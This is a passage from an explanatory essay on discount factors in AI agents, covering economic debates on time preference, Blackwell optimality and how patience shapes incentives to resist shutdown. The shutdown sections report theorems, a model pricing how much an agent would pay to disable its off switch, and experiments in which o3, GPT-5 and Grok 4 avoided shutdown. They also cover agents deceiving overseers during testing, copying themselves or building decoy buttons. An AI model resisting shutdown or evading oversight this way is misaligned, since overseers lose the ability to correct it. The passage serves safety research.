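The economists' most common answer for pure time preference was zero, and 38% gave a figure between 0 and 0.1%. But the mean was 1.1% and the highest answer was 8%. Drupp and colleagues therefore rejected a claim by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change of broad consensus on a rate at or near zero. Over three quarters of the economists found an overall rate of 2% acceptable, though their individual recommendations ranged from 0 to 10%.

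The two professions reached similar overall rates for different reasons. The philosophers' median pure time preference was lower, but their median η was higher, which raises the overall rate if people are getting richer. Only 14 philosophers answered the question about time preference, so their median for it is a rough guide. Some answers also include other reasons for discounting. For example, one economist suggested a pure time preference of about 0.2% to allow for catastrophes.

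Researchers still rely on the economists' answers. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) uses them to convert the results of a survey of about 80,000 members of the public into yearly rates, because the survey measured patience only on an index.

These disagreements matter a great deal for climate policy but very little for most agents. Over a one-month task, a rate of 8% a year reduces the weight of the last reward by only 0.7%. By contrast, γ = 0.99 with one-day steps is equivalent to a rate of 367% a year, about 46 times the highest answer any of the economists gave. A designer may have good technical reasons for such a γ, but no expert in the survey would defend it as a measure of how much the future matters.

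### Choices that don't depend on the rate

Some decisions about the distant future do not depend on the discount rate. Suppose an agent can take a gamble that either ends all future rewards or doubles every one of them. If the gamble succeeds with probability p, it multiplies the expected return by 2p, so it is worth taking whenever p is above one half. The discount rate changes the value of both options by the same proportion, so it does not affect the choice.

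Ord found this pattern in Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma*, which weighs economic gains from advanced AI against the risk of human extinction. Ord showed that the pattern holds for discount weights of almost any shape, provided the gain multiplies the value of every later moment by the same amount, the danger comes at the start, and the choice doesn't change any later risks. One commenter objected that many AI catastrophes wouldn't reduce future value to zero, because people could survive under bad rulers.

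The rate matters again if the agent can wait. Suppose the gamble succeeds with probability 0.6 today or 0.65 in a year, and the agent otherwise earns a steady reward of 1 a year. Waiting is better if γ is above 2/3 per year. Almost every rate that anyone has defended meets this condition, so here too the designer could decide without knowing the exact rate.

### Discounting and the past

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, proposed a stranger objection to pure time preference. If an agent always gives outcomes at earlier calendar dates more weight, then the past matters far more to it than the present. At 5% a year, helping one person 500 years ago would count for as much as helping 72 billion people today. Such an agent would have reason to spend everything it had trying to influence the past, even if it thought it would almost certainly fail.

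Giving no weight to dates before the agent was switched on only delays its incentive to seek time travel. Stuart Armstrong's post *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* describes an agent that discounts at 10% a year and thinks there is a 0.1% chance that time travel is possible. After about 70 years, a reward has only about 0.1% of the weight it would have had on the first day, so a 0.1% chance of returning to the first day and earning the reward there is worth as much as earning it now for certain. After that, the agent would rather look for a time machine than earn rewards in the present.

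Armstrong's solution is to discount only forward from the present and to keep moving the starting point. At each update, the designer sets the weight of past dates to zero or a small value, and gives the agent enough reward to make up for any loss from the change, so that it has no reason to resist. With a constant discount rate, moving the starting point doesn't affect any choice between future rewards.

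A discounting agent could still build other agents to invent time travel later and bring resources back to the present, where reward has full weight. Armstrong suggests limiting how much reward the agent can get at any one moment, so that it would gain less from doing this.

Ordinary reinforcement learning agents don't have this problem, because their return starts with the next reward and gives the past no weight. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that even for an agent with dated weights, the relevant probability is the chance that another hour of research would lead to a time machine, which is much smaller than the chance that time travel is possible.

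The argument is more useful as a test of what a discount rate means. Someone who thinks benefits are worth more just because they come earlier has to accept that people in 1526 mattered billions of times more than people today. A defender of discounting can avoid this by saying that concern should fade with distance from the person choosing. But that claim, like Mogensen's, is about the chooser's relationships rather than the value of the benefits.

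### A narrow task and a single user

The case for a zero rate concerns choices that some people make for others. An agent that handles only its user's own affairs is in a different position. If the user would rather have a holiday this summer than a slightly better one in three years, the agent can book this summer's without treating anyone unfairly. Some philosophers think people should care equally about all parts of their own lives, but even they might object to an assistant that imposed this on its user.

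The agent's reward also may not measure something that matters equally at all times. The argument for a zero rate is that a person's well-being matters as much next year as today, so it applies to γ only if the reward measures well-being. An office robot's reward might instead count the soda cans it collects. If the office closes in December, cans collected in January are worth nothing, and the designer should express this with a deadline or a change in the reward.

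A user's impatience shouldn't reduce the weight of harm to other people. Suppose an agent manages a farm for an owner who discounts at 10% a year, and one pesticide would contaminate the neighbors' wells in 20 years. At the owner's rate, the contamination has 0.14 of the weight it would have today. The neighbors never agreed to that rate, and the delay won't make them any less ill. The designer could give the harm its own, lower rate, but forbidding the pesticide would be simpler. With two rates, the agent would face a conflict between what Beard and Kaczmarek distinguish as an individual's rate and a society's, and Pitis showed that an ordinary reward function can't handle that kind of conflict.

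### Adding up an endless future

Now suppose that the reward does measure well-being, and that the designer wants the agent to care equally about all times. If the task is sure to end, setting γ = 1 is enough. If the task may go on forever, γ = 1 doesn't give the agent a usable objective, because two streams of reward can both add up to infinity even when one is better than the other.

Ramsey avoided this by adding up how far each year falls short of Bliss, instead of its enjoyment. If society reaches Bliss, or approaches it fast enough, the total shortfall is finite, and the best plan makes it as small as possible. But this works only if some plan gets that close. If the highest conceivable reward is 1 per step and the agent can never earn more than 0.9, every plan has an infinite shortfall.

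We might hope for a better rule that treats all steps alike, but the obvious version of equal treatment contradicts itself. Suppose that rearranging the rewards in a stream never changes how good it is. Compare these two streams:

- 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …
- 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

Both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other and they should be equally good. Yet the second is better at the first step and no worse at any other.

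Economists therefore use a weaker requirement, which is that swapping the rewards of any *finite* number of steps makes no difference. They combine it with the Pareto condition, which says that a stream is better if it is better at some step and worse at none. Even these two modest conditions are hard to satisfy together:

- Peter Diamond proved in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) that no numerical score for streams can satisfy both if it also has to be continuous, meaning that tiny changes in the rewards never make the score jump.
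- Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score can satisfy both conditions even if it is allowed to jump. Such a score would need uncountably many separate gaps on the number line, which has room for only countably many.
- Lars-Gunnar Svensson had proved in 1980 that complete *rankings* satisfying both conditions exist, but William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can write one down explicitly.

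An agent needs a rule it can compute, so its designer has to give something up. One option is to call a stream better if its running total eventually stays ahead of the other's. This rule satisfies both conditions but can't rank every pair. For example, the stream 1, −2, 2, −2, 2, … has running totals 1, −1, 1, −1, …, so neither it nor a stream of zeros stays ahead.

| Rule | Swapping finitely many steps makes no difference | Any improvement counts | Can rank every pair of bounded streams |
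|---|---|---|---|
| Constant γ below 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run average reward | Yes | No | Only if the averages exist |
| Running totals | Yes | Yes | No |

### Average reward

Maximizing average reward per step, the usual alternative to discounting in endless tasks, has a different problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik explain in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) that rewards over any finite period don't affect this average. An agent that earns −1,000 per step for a million years and then 1 per step forever has an average of 1, the same as an agent that earns 1 per step from the start.

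A tiny change in behavior can also change the average abruptly. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step but has a one-in-a-billion chance at each step of breaking down permanently, after which it earns nothing. It will break down eventually, so its long-run average is 0, the same as if it had never earned anything. If it had no chance of breaking down, its average would be 1.

An agent that maximizes average reward cares only about the long run, not equally about all times. It gives no weight to any particular year, including this one.

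### Blackwell optimality

A more promising approach, introduced by David Blackwell in 1962, is to look for a policy that stays best however patient the agent becomes. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is best for every γ from some point up to, but not including, 1. The designer only has to decide that the agent should be very patient, not exactly how patient.

Suppose an agent can choose between two plans:

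- *Steady*: earn 1 per step forever.
- *Invest*: earn 0 for 100 steps, then 1.1 per step forever.

The steady plan is worth 1/(1−γ). The investment is worth 1.1 × γ¹⁰⁰/(1−γ), because its rewards start 100 steps later. It is therefore better when 1.1 × γ¹⁰⁰ is greater than 1, that is, when

γ > (1/1.1)^(1/100) ≈ 0.99905.

| γ | Value of *steady* | Value of *invest* | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
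| 0.99 | 100 | 40 | steady |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 995 | steady |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 10,891 | invest |

The agent starts investing once γ passes about 0.99905, and it invests at every higher γ because 1.1 × γ¹⁰⁰ rises with γ. Investing is therefore Blackwell-optimal, and 0.99905 is the Blackwell threshold. A designer who wants a very patient agent doesn't have to choose between 0.9999 and 0.999999, because both produce the same behavior.

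Blackwell optimality also accounts for finite losses that don't affect average reward. If the investment paid only 1 per step after the first 100 steps, the two plans would have the same average reward. But the steady plan would be better at every γ below 1, so it would be the only Blackwell-optimal choice.

Grand-Clément and Petrik show that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell threshold. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so any two policies have equal value either at every γ or at only finitely many. There are finitely many policies to compare if each assigns a fixed action to every state. Above the largest γ at which any two of them change places, their order stays the same. The impossibility results don't prevent this, because they concern rules that must rank all possible streams.

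If there are infinitely many states, there may be no threshold for γ above which one plan is always best. In Hutter's switching task, the reward for switching keeps growing with the wait. A more patient agent waits longer, so no plan remains best all the way up to γ = 1. The best time to switch is step 10 or 11 at γ = 0.99, step 32 at γ = 0.999, and step 100 or 101 at γ = 0.9999.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

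We can't assume that a γ such as 0.9999 is above the threshold in practice, because a small change to the task can move the threshold a long way. If the investment above paid 1.001 per step instead of 1.1, the threshold would rise to about 0.99999, and the effective horizon at the threshold would rise from about 1,050 steps to about 100,000. The threshold approaches 1 as the improvement shrinks toward zero.

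Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, study how high the threshold can be when the rewards are whole numbers of limited size and the probabilities are simple fractions. Earlier researchers found tasks with n states in which the effective horizon at the threshold was on the order of 2^(n/3) steps. Allamigeon and colleagues give a task in which this horizon is at least 2^(n−1) steps.

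In a version of their task with the signs reversed, so that higher numbers are better, the agent can do nothing and earn 0, or give up 1 point to start a series of coin flips. If it gets n − 1 heads in a row, it earns 1 point per step forever. Any tails sends it back to the start, where it must give up another point to try again. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^(n−1), so the agent should expect to lose 2^(n−1) points before it wins. Trying is worthwhile only if its horizon is long enough for the later rewards to make up for this loss.

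Allamigeon and colleagues also prove how long a horizon is sure to be enough for *any* task of a given size. With coin-flip probabilities and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the figures are roughly:

| Number of states | Horizon at the threshold in the coin-flip task | Horizon sure to be enough for any such task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 521 steps | 950,000 steps |
| 20 | 524,000 steps | 740 billion steps |
| 30 | 537 million steps | 6 × 10¹⁷ steps |

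With 30 states, the γ that the coin-flip task requires rounds to 1 in single-precision arithmetic. With 60 states, it rounds to 1 even in double precision. Tasks without randomness can also require a γ very close to 1, though in the hardest known examples it approaches 1 more slowly as the number of states grows.

These are worst cases, and many tasks have much lower thresholds. But a designer usually can't tell whether a task's threshold is low without nearly solving the task, and a very high γ requires a lot of resources. Allamigeon and colleagues note that, for some methods that learn without a model of the environment, the resources needed grow with the cube of the effective horizon. Going from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.9999 would then multiply them by a million.

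Even if this were feasible, a designer might not want the result. A Blackwell-optimal agent will accept any finite loss in exchange for any permanent improvement, however small. If the investment yielded nothing for a million years and then 1.000001 per step, the agent would still choose it over a steady 1. That sacrifice is far larger than the one made by Ramsey's family, which lives on £200 out of £500.

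## How the rate affects incentives to resist shutdown and gain power

A patient agent will accept a large loss now for a lasting gain, and many agents can get a lasting gain by preventing anyone from switching them off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step while it runs and nothing after its overseers shut it down. Shutdown then reduces its discounted total reward by one point for each step of its effective horizon, or 100 points at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.9999. That loss gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown even if it has no fear of death.

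An agent that gives later rewards more weight also has more reason to gain power, such as money, computing time and access to other systems, because these mostly bring rewards later.

### What an agent would pay to stay on

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) quantifies this comparison. An agent earns 1 point per step, and at each step its overseers shut it down for good with probability p. The agent can leave them alone or disable the off switch. Disabling the switch takes one step, loses the agent C points and always works.

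If the agent leaves the switch alone, the risk of shutdown reduces the weight of later rewards just as a risk of breakdown does, so its expected return is

1 / (1 − γ(1−p)).

If it disables the switch, it pays C, earns nothing on that step and then earns 1 point per step forever, which is worth

−C + γ/(1−γ).

When C is zero, the two options are equally good if (1−p)γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0. The solution below 1 is

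γ* = (1 − √p) / (1 − p),

which simplifies to 1/(1 + √p). With a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, γ* is about 0.91, and any agent more patient than that gains by resisting. Its effective horizon at the threshold is only 11 steps, although shutdown is on average about 100 steps away. In general the horizon at the threshold is 1 + 1/√p steps, so an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown at each step needs a horizon of just 1,001 steps.

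When resistance has a cost, the most that the agent would pay is the difference between the two values:

C* = γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−p)).

| γ | Chance of shutdown per step | Most the agent would pay, in steps of reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | nothing |
| 0.9 | 1% | nothing |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.9999 | 1% | 9,900 |

The agents in the first two rows wouldn't resist shutdown even if resisting carried no penalty beyond one lost step of reward, because they care too little about the later steps they would save.

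Now suppose a designer takes the economists' median overall rate of 2% a year and gives it to an agent that acts once a day. Then γ = exp(−0.02/365), or about 0.999945. With a 1% chance of shutdown each day,

C* ≈ 18,250 − 99 ≈ 18,150 days of reward,

which is nearly 50 years. The agent can expect about 100 days of work if it leaves the switch alone, whereas an endless future is worth 50 years of reward to it even after discounting. If the designer instead uses the economists' median pure time preference of 0.5%, the price rises to nearly 200 years. At a rate of zero, no finite price is too high.

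Using the off switch rarely helps less than one might hope:

| Chance of shutdown per day | Most it would pay at γ = 0.99 per day | Most it would pay at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49 days of reward | 18,150 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | nothing | 11,800 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | nothing | 326 days |

If a designer derives a low discount rate from ethics, the agent will have far more to gain from resisting shutdown than an agent with a typical engineering rate.

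These figures depend on strong assumptions, above all that resistance always succeeds and that the reward doesn't penalize it. To relax the first, suppose an attempt works with probability q and a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown. The second option is then worth −C + qγ/(1−γ). With C = 0 and p = 0.01, an agent with γ = 0.99 would resist only if its chance of success were above 51%. At a discount rate of 2% a year with daily steps, the threshold falls to about 1 in 180. Security that deters a moderately patient agent may therefore fail to deter a very patient one.

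As for the second assumption, Saklakov represents an aligned agent as one for which C is enormous, because harming or disobeying people carries a heavy penalty. Such an agent never resists, but a finite penalty prevents resistance only if it exceeds C*, which depends on γ. A penalty of 1,000 points would stop the agent with γ = 0.99 but would have little effect on the one that discounts at 2% a year.

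In the model, p is also fixed and the agent earns as much after a takeover as before. Neither assumption is very realistic. An agent that has locked out its overseers may lose the people who supply its tasks and electricity, which would reduce how much it would give up to take over. But overseers who expect the agent to resist have reason to shut it down first, which raises p and gives the agent more reason to act quickly.

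### Any useful patience creates some incentive

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general result, the Third Theorem, which does not assume a constant discount factor or a fixed chance of shutdown. It concerns streams of utility, where the utility at each step measures how far the agent achieves its goals at that step. A stream can be written as ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, where i is the utility at one step, j is the utility at a later step, and a, b and c are the utilities before, between and after them.

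An agent has *Minimal Patience* if, for at least one such stream, there are positive numbers e, k and l that meet two conditions:

- The agent ranks ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ above the original stream.
- The agent ranks ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩ below the original stream.

In words, the agent would give up e now to gain ke later, and it would turn down an extra e now if taking it meant losing le later. This condition is weak. An agent with a constant γ meets it for two steps n apart whenever k and l are both greater than 1/γⁿ, so any γ above 0 meets it if k and l are large enough.

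The proof compares these streams with ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩, in which someone presses the off button just before the agent would have received j. Thornley assumes that the agent can compare any two streams and that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on what other options are available. These assumptions leave three possibilities.

1. *The agent prefers the full stream to shutdown.* It also prefers giving up e for a later gain to the full stream. By transitivity, it prefers giving up e and staying on to keeping e and shutting down, so it would sacrifice e to prevent the button press.
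2. *The agent prefers shutdown to the full stream.* It prefers the full stream to taking an extra e now at a later cost. It therefore prefers shutdown to having the extra e and staying on, so it would forgo e to bring the button press about.
3. *The agent is indifferent between the two.* Both chains of reasoning then go through, and it would pay to prevent a button press in one case and to cause it in another.

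Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. A useful agent should prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first, so it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. Suppose it is also indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, since a step with no discoveries is worth nothing to it. Then it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It would therefore give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second, and use the time and computing power it would have needed to find them to keep the button unpressed.

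With a constant discount factor γ, the agent would give up at most 101γ facts to interfere with the shutdown button, which is about 50 facts at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The agent needs patience to be useful, but more patience also makes it willing to give up more to interfere with the button.

Designers could respond by training impatient agents, with rewards that shrink quickly over time. Thornley calls this promising but notes that any degree of impatience makes the agent less useful, and any remaining patience gives it some reason to tamper. The approach then works only if people can keep the actual cost of tampering above the highest cost the agent would accept, which Saklakov's C* estimates under simple conditions.

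Designers could also train the agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still mislead the person about to press it, offer them a deal, build a decoy button or copy itself elsewhere. Its dislike might also be strong enough to prevent tampering in every training situation but too weak to stop it from taking an unusually valuable opportunity later. Both worries are more serious for a patient agent, because it will give up more to find a method that its training didn't cover.

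### How many goals favor staying on?

Saklakov's agent earns more by running than by stopping. Some goals don't reward running more than stopping, and a group of theorems is meant to establish how common those goals are. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions and adjusted for discounting. Suppose we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1. In a shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can choose between two states and stay in either, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

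Turner and colleagues' results hold for "most" reward functions in a particular sense. We start with a reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. A claim holds for most reward functions if, whichever one we start with, at least as many shuffles support it as contradict it.

Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold for every γ from 0 to 1. If the futures available to an agent after one action include an exact copy, with relabeled states, of those available after another, then the first action gives the agent at least as much power for most reward functions. Under a further condition on how the agent can reach those states, the first action is also at least as likely to be optimal. But the copy has to match step by step, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have such symmetries.

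The options for staying on often include no exact copy of shutting down. Suppose a robot can switch off now, or walk down a hallway for one step and then stay in a room forever. In this model the "off" state has its own reward, which the robot keeps receiving. The hallway route is not an exact copy of switching off, because switching off puts the robot in a single state from the next step onward. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 0.9 and −10 to the off state, the hallway and the room. At γ = 0.5, one step in the hallway counts as much as all the later steps in the room, so switching off is better whenever the −10 is in either place, which is the case in four of the six arrangements.

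Turner and colleagues prove that agents tend to avoid shutdown, but their proof covers only γ = 1, by which they mean agents that maximize average reward. The hallway doesn't affect that average, because it lasts for only one step. If an agent can settle in at least two places besides the off state, most reward functions favor settling in one of those places over shutting down. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favor staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real score.

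They prove less for γ slightly below 1. Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that strictly increases an agent's power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. But they don't prove that such an action is optimal for most reward functions at those values of γ. They conjecture that very patient agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

A simple case shows how the share of goals changes with patience. Give the robot n rooms at the end of the hallway, and draw all the rewards at random between 0 and 1. On a per-step scale, switching off is worth the off state's reward, and staying on is worth (1−γ) times the hallway's reward plus γ times the best room's. The chance that a random draw falls below some value between 0 and 1 is that value itself, so the chance that staying on is better equals its average worth:

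(1−γ)/2 + γn/(n+1).

| γ | Staying on is better, 3 rooms | Staying on is better, 9 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 86% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 89.6% |
| 1 | 75% | 90% |

In this example, making an already patient agent more patient by raising γ above 0.9 barely changes the share of goals that favor staying on. It mainly increases how much the agent would sacrifice to stay on.

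The discount rate matters more when the alternatives to shutdown take longer to reach. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider an agent that has finished training and enters a new situation. Many goals would explain its behavior in training equally well, including some that differ from the reward its designers used. The paper assumes that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these goals. The agent can either shut down and receive the shutdown state's reward once, or head for a *recurrent* state, which it can keep returning to.

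Suppose an agent's goal gives it 10 points once for shutting down and 0.05 points for each step it spends in a room next door. At γ = 0.99 the room is worth 5 points in total, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes the room worth 1,000 points and shutdown worth 0.05, so the agent stays on. The swapped goal fits the training record just as well as the original, because the agent never saw either state in training.

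The swap works in general. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to the recurrent state. If V is above 1 and the agent still prefers shutdown, the shutdown state must have the higher reward. After the swap, the agent can collect the higher reward V times by staying on or the lower reward once by shutting down, so it stays on. If there are n suitable recurrent states, the swaps turn each goal that favors shutdown into n different goals that favor staying on, so at least n/(n+1) of the goals favor staying on. With nine suitable states, that is at least 90%.

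If the agent first reaches a room at step d and then stays there, V = γ^(d−1)/(1−γ), which increases with γ. A recurrent state is suitable only if V is above 1, so n grows with γ.

| Steps to reach the room | The room counts if γ is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.966 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 |

With one room at each of these distances, an agent with γ = 0.9 has two suitable rooms, so at least two thirds of its possible goals favor staying on. At γ = 0.99 the minimum share is three quarters, and at γ = 0.999 it is four fifths.

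Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent has learned a goal, all rewards are zero or positive, there are finitely many states and actions, and nothing the agent can reach from the new situation appeared in training. They also assume that every goal consistent with training is equally likely, and their result depends mostly on this assumption.

### Do the theorems predict real resistance?

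Two papers from June 2026 question how much follows from these results. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that we learn little about an agent with a particular goal by counting shuffled goals. Suppose someone could help an old woman across the street or rob her, and prefers to help. Swapping the values of the two outcomes gives us a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more swaps that favor crime, but it doesn't make this person more likely to commit a crime, because their values came from their upbringing and not from shuffling.

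Thorstad also shows how easily the count can change by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it counts sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the rest of the world has three rooms, then at γ = 1 about 97% of randomly drawn reward functions favor going to Dreamland. Either designers can solve the problem by adding harmless states, or a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to the agent's incentives.

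Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that designers try to choose good rewards, and that their count describes what to expect of an arbitrary reward function when we have no other information. That description is fair, but it makes the result a weak basis for predicting what a carefully trained agent will do. Thorstad's summary also overstates the theorem by presenting the preference for the rooms over shutdown as holding at any discount factor. Turner and colleagues prove the result about shutdown only for γ = 1.

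Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a similar objection to Krakovna and Kramar. Modern systems learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones, so an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never seen one. An agent could likewise learn from other requests that it should honor a request to shut down. Thorstad grants that current training may include too few such requests, and that adding more could make agents safer.

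Thorstad disagrees with Thornley, arguing that a request to stop changes the agent's choice. A dog may want to eat something disgusting but still drop it when its owner says so. An agent that cares about harm may prefer to stop when its overseers urgently ask it to, because their request is evidence that carrying on would do harm. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike defying them, regardless of the consequences. Thornley's defenders could answer that a powerful agent may misunderstand what people want or care little about it. Thorstad replies that they would need to argue for this separately, since an agent would have to be much worse than imperfectly aligned to ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

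These objections weaken the counting theorems more than Saklakov's calculation, which starts from a given reward and so doesn't depend on how many other goals the agent might have had. The calculation is still conditional, and Thorstad is right that an agent may care about obedience. But if the agent weighs obedience against other values, γ determines how strong that value has to be. At 2% a year in the daily example, it would have to outweigh up to 18,150 days of reward. An agent avoids this problem at any γ if it treats a shutdown request as a limit on what it may do and doesn't weigh it against future reward.

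Thorstad is also right that resisting shutdown falls far short of catastrophe. An agent can value its options without wanting to control humanity, just as most people value money without robbing banks. None of the theorems measures how much harm an agent would do to avoid shutdown.

Experiments on language models don't settle the matter. Thorstad reviews one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of them (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The most forceful wording cut it to 2% for Grok 4 as well. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained exactly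 how to comply.

Confusion about which instruction came first explains much of this behavior better than a long horizon does. The researchers didn't vary how much the models cared about later rewards, so we can't tell from the results whether more patient models resist shutdown more.

### Patience without a stake in survival

Thornley's proof requires that the agent can compare any two streams. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes dropping that requirement by training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. For example, a fact-finding agent with such preferences prefers finding 100 facts to finding 90 when both runs last ten steps, but has no preference between any ten-step run and any hundred-step run.

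Under POST, the agent has no preference between a short run with 10 facts and a long run with 50, but it isn't indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, and preferred a long run with 51 facts to one with 50, then by transitivity it would have to prefer the long run with 51 facts to the short run. The agent still has no preference between those two under POST, so the argument that it would give something up to stay on doesn't apply.

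In real choices, a run could have any of several lengths. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads an agent to maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose a run will last either 10 or 100 steps, and the agent can work normally or spend a little effort interfering with the off button.

| | Chance of a long run | Facts if the run is short | Facts if the run is long | Expected facts |
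|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 50% | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Interfere | 90% | 9 | 99 | 90 |

An ordinary agent with γ = 1 interferes with the button because that makes a long run more likely. A POST agent compares the options separately for each run length. Working normally yields an extra fact in both a short run and a long one, so the agent leaves the button alone. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as an agent that never gives up anything of value to shift probability from one run length to another.

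The agent can still be patient within a run. Suppose it could build a tool that reduces its output to 5 facts in a short run but raises it to 150 in a long one. If it gives the two lengths equal weight, it builds the tool, because the average rises from 55 to 77.5. A designer could in principle choose γ from a judgment about how much the future matters, even if that means a discount rate of only 2% a year, without making 50 years of future reward a reason for the agent to resist shutdown.

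Cullen and colleagues have trained agents toward this goal in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the run longer. Their method reduces the reward for run lengths the agent has already chosen often, but does not discount rewards for arriving later. The agents learned to choose the available lengths about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible given each length.

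Thorstad objects that this gives up too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or two in a longer one. An ordinary agent always extends the run and gets two coins, while the POST agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer run offers 100 coins, the POST agent averages 50.5, and its loss grows without limit as the longer run offers more coins. Yet the POST agent gets a perfect score for usefulness as Cullen and colleagues define it, because they compare the coins it collects only with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. They acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

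The method is meant to cause part of this loss. Overseers who want a longer run can extend it themselves, and they were worried about agents that extend it on their own initiative. Other losses are harder to justify. An agent that ignores how likely each run length is may prepare for a long run that will almost certainly not happen. If the long run in the last example had only a 1% chance, building the tool would reduce the expected number of facts from 10.9 to about 6.5, but an agent that gave both lengths equal weight would still build it.

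## Choosing a high rate to make an agent safer

An agent that gives almost no weight to next year has little reason to plan a takeover that pays off next year. Some people who write about AI safety therefore propose choosing a discount rate for safety, even if it badly understates how much the future matters. A designer who does this is using the rate to restrain the agent, rather than inferring it from how much the agent should care about the future.

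### Steep discounts, deadlines and strict myopia

The simplest proposal, which has circulated on online forums, is to discount the agent's future rewards with a very short half-life. The usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which could make vastly more by taking over the Earth. By one rough estimate, the gain is 10³⁰ times an ordinary reward. That is about 2¹⁰⁰, so a delay of 100 half-lives cancels it out. More generally, if a harmful plan yields G times the reward of honest work, it stops being worthwhile once it takes more than log₂ G half-lives.

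| Gain from the harmful plan | Half-lives that cancel it | If the half-life is an hour | If the half-life is a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 | 10 hours | 10 days |
| 1 million times | 20 | 20 hours | 20 days |
| 10³⁰ times | 100 | about 4 days | 100 days |

The proposal is attractive because a huge increase in the prize requires only a modest increase in the delay.

A steep discount might also make agents easier to test. A patient agent with bad goals has reason to behave well while people are watching, because they would otherwise switch it off. Suppose its overseers give it a chance to steal material for 10 extra paperclips, but by behaving well it could take over in a week and make 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips. If rewards lose 35% of their weight every hour (γ = 0.65), the takeover is worth about 0.0002 paperclips today, so the agent steals the material and reveals its bad goals. The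 designer has to choose the rate carefully, because with γ = 0.7 per hour the same takeover is worth 57 paperclips and the agent would wait.

A second version replaces the discount with a deadline. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* describes an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whose utility drops to zero at a fixed time and stays there. A deception takes time to devise and more time to pay off. If the deadline comes before the payoff, the oracle gains nothing by deceiving anyone. It might describe the scheme to its overseers if they reward it for that, since it can't use the scheme itself. The post recommends a tamper-proof clock, perhaps driven by radioactive decay, because an agent could otherwise slow the clock to delay its deadline and keep collecting reward.

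The most extreme version is strict myopia, with γ = 0. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates it with a button that gives the agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A strictly myopic agent should press the button every time. An agent that doesn't press it gives up reward now for more later, as a deceptive agent does when it behaves well in training to get its way afterward.

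These ideas work best in combination. Suppose a designer gives an agent a constant γ of 0.65 per hour and caps its reward at 10 points an hour. Everything after the first day is then worth at most

0.65²⁴ × 10 / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.0009 points

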